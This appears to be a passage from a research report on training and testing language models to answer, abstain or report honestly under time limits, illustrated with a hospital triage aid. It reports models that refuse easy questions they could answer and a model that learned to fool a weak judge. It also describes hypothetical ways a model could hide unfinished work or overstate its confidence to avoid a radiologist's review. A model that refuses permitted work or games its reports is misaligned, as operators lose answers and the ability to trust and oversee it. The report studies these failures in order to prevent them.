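A supplier judged by its timeout rate has a reason to make its aid guess, and ordinary training also pushes language models to guess. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker scores them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Typically the checker looks only at the finished attempt and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including running out of tokens. If each attempt may use 8,000 tokens, one that finds the answer at token 2,000 scores the same as one that finds it at token 7,900, although only the first would have an answer if it were interrupted halfway. This training therefore gives no reward for having a usable answer early, or for reporting that there is none.

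### A reward at every cut-off

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model as if its thinking budget were random. It scores each attempt at several possible budgets and weights each score by that budget's probability.

For each problem, the model writes eight chains of reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens. The software cuts each chain at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut-off, it inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and has the model write four short answers from what it has so far. The score at that cut-off is the share of the four answers that are right. The method adds less than 10% to the training time.

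The software must then assign credit to each part of the reasoning. A token cannot affect answers written before it, so the software credits it only with the scores from later cut-offs. It then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the attempt would have scored anyway. The difference is the advantage, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. The standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average final score of all attempts at the problem as the baseline for every token. Qi and colleagues mix the group's average with the attempt's own earlier scores, giving those scores more weight as the attempt goes on.

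Suppose one attempt gets every answer wrong at the first two cut-offs and every answer right at the last two, while the group averages 25%, 25%, 50% and 50% correct. If the four budgets are equally likely and an earlier score's weight halves with each step back, the advantages are as follows.

| Stretch of reasoning | Reward from its end onwards | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–2,000 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
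| Tokens 2,001–4,000 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| Tokens 4,001–6,000 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Tokens 6,001–8,000 | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.112 |

The stretch in which the answer appeared gets the most credit. The version of GRPO that Qi and colleagues used for comparison would give every token the same advantage, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The same model writes the reasoning and the short answers, but the method trains the two skills separately. It compares each short answer only with others written from the same piece of reasoning, and it gives all four cut-offs equal weight. This trains the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, which models often do badly when interrupted.

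Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,315 mathematics problems and tested it on five other sets.

| Training | Average accuracy over 32 budgets | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, four budgets equally likely | 46.0% | 52.5% |

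The full method beats GRPO by 3.0 points on average over the budgets. The better baseline and the separate training of short answers account for 1.9 of these points. Random budgets add the other 1.1 but lose 0.2 points at full length. A simpler remedy, penalising long reasoning, also shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy and made training unstable. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the gain in average accuracy peaked at about five points, but the results at full length were noisy.

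Anytime training improves a model's early answers, but it does not teach the model to say which of them are doubtful, because the reward still depends only on whether the answer is right. If a model has a 10% chance of being right when interrupted, it does best by guessing without saying that it is unsure.

### Pairs of good and bad reasoning

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also aims for better early answers but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method puts preference data in the prompt as examples. These data are pairs of outputs, one better than the other, that developers normally use for training.

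The model first writes 64 chains of reasoning for a problem. Software cuts them to the same length, has the model answer from each one, and scores the answers. It then pairs a chain that led to a good answer with one that led to a worse one. Because both chains are the same length, the pair shows how to use a given number of tokens well. For each length, the prompt includes the pair with the widest gap in score. Trip planning uses eight pairs, with lengths from 100 to 800 tokens. The prompt leaves out the answers so that the model learns from the reasoning instead of copying a result.

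The researchers tested seven models on trip planning, contest mathematics and science questions. All seven improved their average score across budgets and tasks. GPT-4o rose from 37.0% to 38.9%, and GPT-oss-120B rose from 44.4% to 61.5%. GPT-oss-120B reached only 56.7% when shown just the good examples, so the bad ones helped too. Part of its gain may come from fixing an unusual weakness, because it had originally scored worse at the largest budgets than on average. GPT-oss-120B's average score in mathematics fell slightly.

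An operator who cannot retrain a model could still use this method if there are practice problems whose answers software can score. Zhang and colleagues leave training on the pairs to future work.

### Recognising when there is enough information

In both methods, someone else decides when the model stops. *CaRT* ("Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination"; Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decide for itself.

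Their main test is a medical interview in which one model questions a simulated patient, another makes the diagnosis, and the model in training decides when to stop asking. The researchers look for a question whose answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. They label the conversation ending with that answer "terminate". They then replace only the last question and answer with a pair that leaves the chance below 30%, and label this version "continue". For a patient with a headache, for example, the decisive question might be whether he has hit his head, and the replacement might ask about allergies.

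The two conversations have the same number of questions, so the model cannot learn to stop merely because a conversation is long. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew, whatever the patient had said. GPT-4o also writes an explanation for each label, and the model learns to produce the explanation before its decision.

A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way stopped at better moments than the original model or one with ordinary fine-tuning. Its lead was smaller on skin diseases, which were not in its training data, but the other two models did worse there than asking a fixed number of questions. The method also raised accuracy and used fewer tokens on contest mathematics. Removing a single step of reasoning rarely changed the outcome in mathematics, so the researchers removed longer stretches, which may reintroduce the length shortcut.

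There is stronger evidence for the altered conversations than for the explanations. When the researchers asked models to sort 102 conversations into "terminate" and "continue", the original model got 56.7% right, a model trained on altered pairs alone got 84.9%, and one trained with the full method got 66.3%. The full method did better when a simple classifier used the models' internal activations, but the test set for that classifier was small.

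CaRT addresses whether more information would help. An AI system assisting a doctor also needs a way to decide what to do when it has 20 seconds left and still lacks the decisive answer.

### A reward for "I don't know"

Telling a model that errors carry heavy penalties may not be enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

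The alternative is to put the cost into the training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and an abstention earns a, which lies between the two. A model that is right with probability p then earns more by answering if

p > (λ + a) / (1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule again. With a = 0, the required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 83% for a penalty of 5, and 95% for a penalty of 20.

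Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. On logic puzzles, a model trained without a penalty got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. On harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 reduced errors from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75% but lowered the share of right answers by about 26 points. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

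*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. It tested an 8-billion-parameter model on factual questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer, in theory | Abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the abstention rate in the expected direction, but it can give much less control over that rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, retrained another model with five rewards for abstaining. When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further to 0 made little difference.

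A likely cause is that GRPO, in its original form, divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, this division means the size of the gap between their scores has no effect. An abstention that scores 0.1 more than an error is then reinforced just as strongly as one that scores 1 more. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without this division, which may explain why their penalties produced a clearer range of behaviour.

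### Better answers or better judgement?

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it withholds the right cases, or because the training has also made it better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated these effects in October 2026. Let r₀ be the model's error rate before training and c its coverage afterwards. The error rate among its answers is then

r₀/c − G − D·(1 − c)/c,

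where G is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 20 questions, 16 of which it previously got wrong, and corrects four of its other errors. It then makes 20 errors in 80 answers, a rate of 25%. Without the four corrections, the rate would be 30%.

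The researchers compared TruthRL with the untrained model, which abstained when its semantic entropy, or disagreement among repeated answers, exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, D was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the threshold. TruthRL had therefore learned to abstain well, but no better than a method that needs no training. Its advantage came from G, which averaged 5.1%.

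An alternative called TAPS trains a model only for accuracy and adds a confidence threshold afterwards. Its best version estimates confidence with a probe of the model's internal activations. When both methods answered the same share of questions, its error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from one reasoning model, where the difference was about five points. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse on average.

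The greater benefit at a deadline is that an operator can move the threshold without retraining the model, for example when the radiologist is busy. The choice of estimator also matters, because semantic entropy required ten extra answers per question, while the probe adds almost no time.

Mohamadi and colleagues, however, found that whenever errors carried a penalty, training a model to abstain worked better than setting a threshold on the confidence it stated in words. Measuring confidence with a probe instead might have narrowed that gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left out every question on which any method failed to give a valid answer, so their results do not show which method works better when a deadline cuts a run off.

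### Training for honest reports

Even a well-trained model will sometimes leave work unfinished, and rewarding it for looking successful encourages it to hide this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the model separately for admitting it. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and reports any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

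In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then reported in its confession that it had not complied. If the triage aid wrote "Head CT analysed" after reading 20 of 32 slices, an honest confession would list the unread slices as a failure.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it broke instructions in 30% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one breach in seven.

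In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, so its true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, even though an equally weak judge graded them. According to OpenAI, this is because a truthful account is usually easier to produce than a coherent invented one.

Confessions do not prevent the bad behaviour, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. Most of the cases that confessions missed occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. An aid that does not detect that 12 slices are missing cannot report it, so the hospital still needs software that counts slices. Operators would also have to reserve time before the deadline for the model to write its confession.

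### When refusing pays too well

An abstention reward lets a model avoid losses without solving anything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it tried to answer one fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties on hard questions had taught it to refuse easy ones too.

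Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and might expect it to stop such a collapse. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail to do so. If p is the probability that the model tries to answer, both the push from the reward and the pull towards the original model are proportional to

p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.008 when p is 0.008, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets hardly any signal to start again. Its average reward still rises from below zero towards zero, so the developer's chart shows steady improvement. A larger model also collapsed, and began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

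The logic puzzles show a similar pattern. Mohamadi and colleagues' model trained without a penalty would have lost 2.36 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20, while the model trained with that penalty abstained on every puzzle. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training, but this rate later fell to about 10%.

Under a deadline, a model can also stall. If running out of time is rewarded the same as abstaining, the model has no reason to stop and report that it is stuck. Mohamadi and colleagues penalized an overlong attempt half as much as a wrong answer and did not penalize abstentions, so a timely "I don't know" scores better than an overrun. But abstaining at the first token scores the same as abstaining after a serious attempt. Wei and colleagues tried an extra reward that could counter this, given for abstaining on questions the model had failed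 in all of 256 earlier attempts. It slightly lowered their overall score, probably because the list of failed questions went out of date as the model improved.

Che and colleagues' own remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence, and the operator applies a threshold only in use. The reward is

2·Y + 1 − (Y − q)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reported confidence. The factor of 2 prevents another failure. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 30% would earn 0.79 on average, while one that gives a certainly wrong answer and reports 0% would earn 1. With the first term, the honest attempt earns 1.39 and the wrong answer still earns 1.

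This training raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. One run on the larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A simple probe supplied the confidence in these tests, so Che and colleagues have not shown that the method works for confidence stated in words.

### Hedging and false confidence

If a judge gives partial credit to wrong answers that carry a warning, a model can also protect its score by attaching a warning to every answer, even when there is no particular reason for doubt. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check, because a language model acting as judge may give such credit.

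Scoring a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was right penalizes blanket hedging. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its answers and a 10% chance on the other half. Reporting 50% for every answer gives an average squared penalty of 0.25 per answer, while reporting 90% for the first half and 10% for the second gives 0.09.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of reward on confidence stated in words, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions that require combining several documents. When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Adding the squared penalty reduced the gap to 3 points, and accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% without it. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap fell from 46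 points to 21, which is still too large for an operator to rely on the stated confidence without checking it.

Damani and colleagues warn against a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the model's confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. If a right answer earns 1 point, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model would do better not to try.

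A model might also overstate its confidence to avoid review. Suppose the hospital sends every answer below 80% confidence to the radiologist, and the supplier subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each referral. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 80% adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected squared penalty but avoids the 0.05 deduction, so the model's expected reward rises by 0.04.

Neither Che and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues tested a model whose reward depended on avoiding review, so this risk is still hypothetical. Applying the threshold only after training, as Che and colleagues propose, would remove the direct incentive to avoid review. That incentive could return if the supplier later retrained the aid on records that count referred scans as failures. Occasionally checking high-confidence answers would help the hospital notice if this happened.

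## How should behaviour at a deadline be tested?

Checking an aid's high-confidence answers misses the cases it never finished. A test of behaviour at a deadline has to count those cases, but some common measures leave them out.

### Accuracy among finished answers

Suppose a tester stops the aid after 20 seconds on each of 100 head scans. The aid has finished only the ten easiest and got all ten right, so its accuracy among finished answers is 100%. When the tester lets it run for 60 seconds per scan, it finishes 90 and gets 81 right. Its accuracy among finished answers falls to 90%, although the hospital now has 81 correct levels instead of ten.

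The measure can also make a slow model look better than it is. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, had ten open models attempt 1,387 competition mathematics problems ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
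| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

Qwen3.5 9B is marginally the best of the four in the last column, yet it ran out of tokens in almost one attempt in ten. Counting only right answers has a different weakness, because it doesn't separate unfinished attempts from wrong answers. Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B get nearly the same share right, but Qwen3.5 9B mostly fails by not finishing and Qwen3 14B by answering wrongly. An operator can catch unfinished attempts with a timer, but catching wrong answers takes someone who can check them.

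### Right, wrong or unfinished

Jiang and colleagues' method, CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), keeps the three outcomes apart at every budget. For a budget of B tokens, let F₁(B) be the probability that the model has finished with a right answer, F₂(B) that it has finished with a wrong one, and S(B) that it is still working. Then

F₁(B) + F₂(B) + S(B) = 1,

and accuracy among finished answers is F₁/(F₁ + F₂), which ignores S.

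One of their problems is to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, the model Qwen3-8B found it after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made a division error, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit. The outcomes of these three attempts at different budgets are as follows.

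| Budget | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 3 | undefined |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Doubling the budget from 2,000 tokens halves the accuracy among finished answers, although the number of right answers stays the same.

CRATER uses mathematics from medical studies in which patients may die of different causes or still be alive when the study ends. An attempt that hits the 4,096-token limit is like a surviving patient. It would have needed at least that many tokens, but nobody knows how many more, or whether its answer would have been right. CRATER uses only this known minimum, so it neither discards the attempt nor treats it as an error.

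To get the three probabilities, the method estimates two rates at each point: how fast unfinished attempts are finishing right (h₁) and how fast they are finishing wrong (h₂). Suppose 40 of 100 scans are unfinished at second 30, and over the next ten seconds 12 of them finish right and four finish wrong. Then F₁ rises by 12 percentage points, F₂ rises by four, and S falls from 40% to 24%. In continuous form,

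S(B) = exp(−∫₀ᴮ (h₁ + h₂) du), F₁(B) = ∫₀ᴮ S·h₁ du, F₂(B) = ∫₀ᴮ S·h₂ du.

The rates depend on the model, the number of tokens so far and a numerical summary of the question, so CRATER can make a forecast before the model starts. On new questions, its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.091, a modest improvement on 0.097 without information about the question and 0.094 with rates that stayed constant over time.

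For all ten models, the rate at which attempts finished with a correct answer rose early and then fell. An attempt that has run for a long time is therefore less likely to finish correctly in the next hundred tokens than one near the peak. But some attempts still finish correctly after the peak, so the peak isn't necessarily the best time to stop.

### Choosing a model and a budget in advance

Jiang and colleagues used the forecasts for routing, which means choosing a model for each question before generating anything. Their router also chose one of eight token limits, which gave it 80 combinations of model and limit. It favoured combinations with a high F₁ and a low expected cost, which is the model's price per token times the average number of tokens the model would use before finishing or hitting the limit.

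| | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B for every question | 97.30% | 2.38% | 0.32% | 36,878 |
| CRATER router | 96.42% | 2.46% | 1.12% | 17,190 |

The router reduced the mean cost by 53.39% and the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the drop in right answers came from unfinished attempts, which more than tripled. A hospital might accept this if every unfinished case reaches a person, but not if unfinished cases sit in a queue that nobody checks.

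The prices are hypothetical, and the savings shrink if the prices do not reflect differences in model size. A simpler router, which looked up similar past questions, saved 43.95% with about the same accuracy. The CRATER router also kept the full limit of 4,096 tokens in most of its choices, so the experiment does not show how much choosing a budget helps.

The researchers also examined what happens when a system may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With ten attempts of 512 tokens each, this formula predicted success on 90% of questions, but the observed rate was 51%. The formula fails because a model that gets a question wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. A tester who treats every question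 as a 50% chance will expect ten attempts to succeed 99.9% of the time, but they will succeed only 50% of the time. Correcting for this variation between questions lowered the prediction to 52%.

### Scoring with a confidence target

The three outcomes still need weights before anyone can rank systems by them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model a confidence target t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then expects

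p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is above t. This is Chow's rule with the threshold written into the question. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. The 2025 text gives 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.

Suppose a hospital sets t at 0.75 and tests three systems on 100 cases.

| | System A | System B | System C |
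|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Declared abstentions | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Silent timeouts | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy among finished answers | 70% | 92% | 90% |
| Score | 70 − 90 = −20 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 45 − 15 = 30 |
| Score if each silence costs 1 | −20 | 45 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

System A has the most right answers and would come first in an ordinary ranking, but it scores less than a system that abstains on every case. C is almost as accurate as B on the cases it finishes. Its score of 30 counts a silent timeout the same as a declared abstention, although a silent timeout may leave the radiologist unaware of the case.

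The right penalty for silence depends on what the hospital's other software does. If the worklist detects every missing level within a second and alerts her, silence does little more harm than abstention. If nothing detects it, a penalty of 1 may be too low. With any penalty above 0.6, C scores lower than a system that always abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) counts an empty or truncated output as an error, which would give C a score of −120.

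The ranking also depends on t. B beats A only if t is above about 0.29, where the penalty for an error exceeds 0.4. The hospital should therefore fix t and the penalty for silence before it sees any results, so that a supplier can't pick the values that favour its product.

### Do models follow the target?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried stated targets on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the target rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

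In one test of a simple precaution, the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated target, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the model would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. With a stated penalty of 1, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

A high abstention rate does not prove that a model is following the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the value of t.

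Moon's test is easy to copy. A tester asks the same questions at several targets and looks for any that the model declines at a low target but answers at a higher one. A model that followed the rule and had fixed beliefs about its chances of being right would never do this. Without the extra line, one version did so on 40% of questions, although the average was 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated target may change how sure the model is.

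A tester also has to decide what counts as an abstention. In Moon's main test, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and a grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions although their first sentence did not declare one. A radiologist with ten seconds to read may miss an abstention that comes later, so a deadline test should perhaps give full credit only for a declaration at the start.

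### Answering selectively at different budgets

The tests described so far gave each system one budget. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, varied both the budget and the confidence threshold. They made two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, think for a set number of tokens between 500 and 8,000 on 30 contest problems. If a model tried to stop early, the software added the word "Wait". At the limit, the software forced an answer and accepted it only if the model had assigned the answer's tokens a probability above the threshold.

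Accuracy rose with the budget when there was no threshold, but with a high threshold, accuracy among the accepted answers could fall as the budget grew, because the models also began to answer harder problems. Adding budget as a dimension turns the risk–coverage curve into a surface.

The researchers then scored the results with a penalty of 0 for a wrong answer ("Exam Odds"), 1 ("Jeopardy Odds") or 20 ("High-Stakes Odds"). The two models did about equally well at Exam Odds. At Jeopardy Odds with a threshold of 0.95, R1-32B was clearly better at large budgets, a difference that the usual scoring had not shown. The test had only thirty problems, but it shows that a single kind of scoring can easily miss a difference that matters to an operator.

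In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to 32,000 tokens. They saved the full chains of reasoning from 64 runs on each of 30 newer contest problems. They then cut each chain every 1,000 tokens and had the model answer from its reasoning up to that point. The model stopped once its certainty, defined as the lowest probability it gave to any token of its answer, reached 0.99.

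With a penalty of 1, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached its best score, 6.91 out of 30, at 11,000 tokens. By 31,000 tokens the score had fallen to −0.78. A comparison of scores at different penalties shows that the model was then getting about 14 problems right and 15 wrong, and abstaining on only one. Its certainty had kept rising after its accuracy levelled off, so the threshold stopped filtering out errors. The researchers also kept late answers that had never reached the threshold, which may explain part of the fall. The score of Phi 4, a stronger model, fell only from 18.03 at 20,000 tokens to 17.33 at 31,000.

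A tester who tried the DeepSeek model only at its largest token budget would conclude that it was useless at this penalty, even though it was worth using at 11,000 tokens.

### One score for all budgets

A buyer who compares several systems may want a single number. Zhang and colleagues, who prompted models with pairs of good and bad reasoning, also defined the Anytime Index. It is the area under the curve of quality against budget, divided by the largest area possible:

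Σ ½(Q*ₜ + Q*ₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / ((b_T − b₁)·Q_max),

where b₁ to b_T are the budgets, Q*ₜ is the best average quality at any budget up to bₜ, and Q_max is the best quality any of the compared methods reached. A method that is good early scores higher than one that becomes good only at the end.

Suppose an aid's quality is 0.4 at second 10, 0.7 at second 20, 0.8 at second 40 and 0.6 at second 60, and no competitor exceeds 0.8. Because the index keeps the best value so far, it treats the last value as 0.8 and comes to 0.91. With the true value of 0.6, it would be 0.86. GPT-oss-120B's average quality was 44.4% across budgets and only 37.7% at the largest, but its index was 54.7%. An operator cannot go back to a better early answer unless the system has saved it and can tell that it was better.

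For deadlines, a better score uses the actual outcomes and weights each budget by how often a deadline falls there:

Σ w_b · [F₁(b) − (t/(1 − t))·F₂(b) − s·N(b)],

where w_b is the share of deadlines at b, N(b) is the share of cases that end in silence, and s is the charge for silence. Declared abstentions score 0. Suppose t is 0.75, s is 1, and two aids perform as follows.

| | Second 20 | Second 60 |
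|---|---|---|
| Aid X | 50% right, 4% wrong, 46% silent: score −0.08 | 85% right, 5% wrong, 10% silent: score 0.60 |
| Aid Y | 60% right, 5% wrong, 35% abstentions: score 0.45 | 70% right, 5% wrong, 25% abstentions: score 0.55 |

X is better if the deadline always falls at second 60. If one deadline in five falls at second 20 instead, X averages 0.46 and Y 0.53. Y scores higher once about 9% of deadlines fall at second 20. The hospital can use its own records of when radiologists open scans to decide how much weight to give each deadline.

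### Tokens and seconds

Most of these tests measure time in tokens, but a patient's deadline is in seconds. At 64 tokens a second, Qwen3-8B takes 23 seconds to give its right answer to the factor problem and 47 seconds to give its wrong one. On a busy server at half that speed, the same answers take 46 and 95 seconds, so with a 60-second deadline the model would time out before giving the wrong answer.

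*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that the same token budget can take different amounts of time depending on how the server groups requests and shares its processors. It recommends reporting the median time and the 95th and 99th percentiles. Tokens are an even poorer guide to time for agents because, as *Timely Machine* (2026) notes, an agent also waits for its tools.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of clock matters. Its 50 tasks include bidding in a live auction and steering a snake in a video game. One clock stops while the model thinks, another runs in real time, and a third advances one second for every 64 tokens the model writes.

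| Success rate with high reasoning effort | Clock stops | Token clock | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The two models are equally good when the clock stops while they think. The fall from the first column to the second comes from the number of tokens they use, and the further fall comes from their servers delivering those tokens more slowly than the assumed 64 a second. A faster server could recover only the further fall. More reasoning effort helped all six models in this comparison when the clock stopped, but had mixed effects when it ran.

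A clock that does not depend on the server's speed makes comparisons between models fairer. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office days, advances its clock only when the agent makes a call, so every model gets the same simulated day. It cites a result from an older benchmark, Gaia2, in which one model's success on time-sensitive tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4% when the clock no longer counted the time the model took to write. A hospital that wants to know whether its own aid will be on time still needs to measure it in real seconds, on its own computers, at its busiest hour.

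### A test protocol

The hospital could combine these ideas in a test with the following parts.

| Part | What the tester varies | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise stops | The second at which the aid must answer, without notice | Right, wrong, abstained or silent; whether the worklist holds a complete level |
| Announced deadlines | A limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds, given at the start | The same outcomes, plus overruns and warnings |
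| Human response | A reply after 5 seconds, after 35, too late or never | Whether the aid asked in time and the fallback took effect |
| Report check | The cause of the timeout | Differences between the aid's report and the logs |
| Team trial | Quiet and busy shifts, with and without the aid | Right levels in time and waits for all patients |

One saved run can be used to test many surprise stops. *AlphaDiana* (2026) re-scored the same attempts at 17 shorter time limits, counting a right answer as a failure if it came too late. This works only for limits the system did not know about. A system that knows its deadline might plan its work differently, so announced deadlines need fresh runs. If the aid gets 60 of 100 scans right with a 30-second limit it knew about and 48 when stopped at second 30 without notice, knowing the deadline helped it get 12 more scans right. Some tests should also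 stop the aid while it is writing its level, to check that no half-written result reaches the worklist.

Tests should also vary their wording, because people in a hurry ask for short answers. Wu and colleagues' interruption tests included requests to hurry. Moon found that a request for brevity can undo training. Moon trained one model to decline doubtful questions, and it answered only 1% of them at t = 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 90%.

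With announced deadlines, the tester can also check whether the aid warns when it will be late. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe a benchmark called BAGEN that tests whether agents warn that a task is unlikely to fit its budget. The tester should record how early each warning comes and count false warnings, because otherwise an aid could pass by always warning.

To check the aid's reports, testers need ordinary software to keep a log that the aid cannot edit. Suppose 200 runs time out and the aid sends 180 reports, of which 171 match the log. A tester who looks only at the reports finds that 95% are accurate. But only 85.5% of the timeouts led to an accurate report, because 9 reports were inaccurate and 20 were never sent. Ignoring the missing reports is the same mistake as measuring accuracy only among finished answers.

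The team trial can change the ranking again. Suppose the radiologist gets 90% of referred cases right, the hospital's preset level is right 40% of the time, and nobody checks the levels that the systems assign. In a quiet hour she handles all 35 of B's abstentions, and the team gets about 92 of 100 levels right in time (60 + 31.5). In a busy hour she reaches only ten of them, and the total falls to 79 (60 + 9 + 10). A stays at 70 in both, and C reaches 65 if all its silent cases get the preset level. B is still the best, but its lead over A falls from about 22 to 9 when she is busy. If she had no time to help, B would still lead A by 74 to 70, but it would fall behind if the preset level were also right less than about 29% of the time. The trial should therefore include the busiest hours, and it should also count the delay to other patients.

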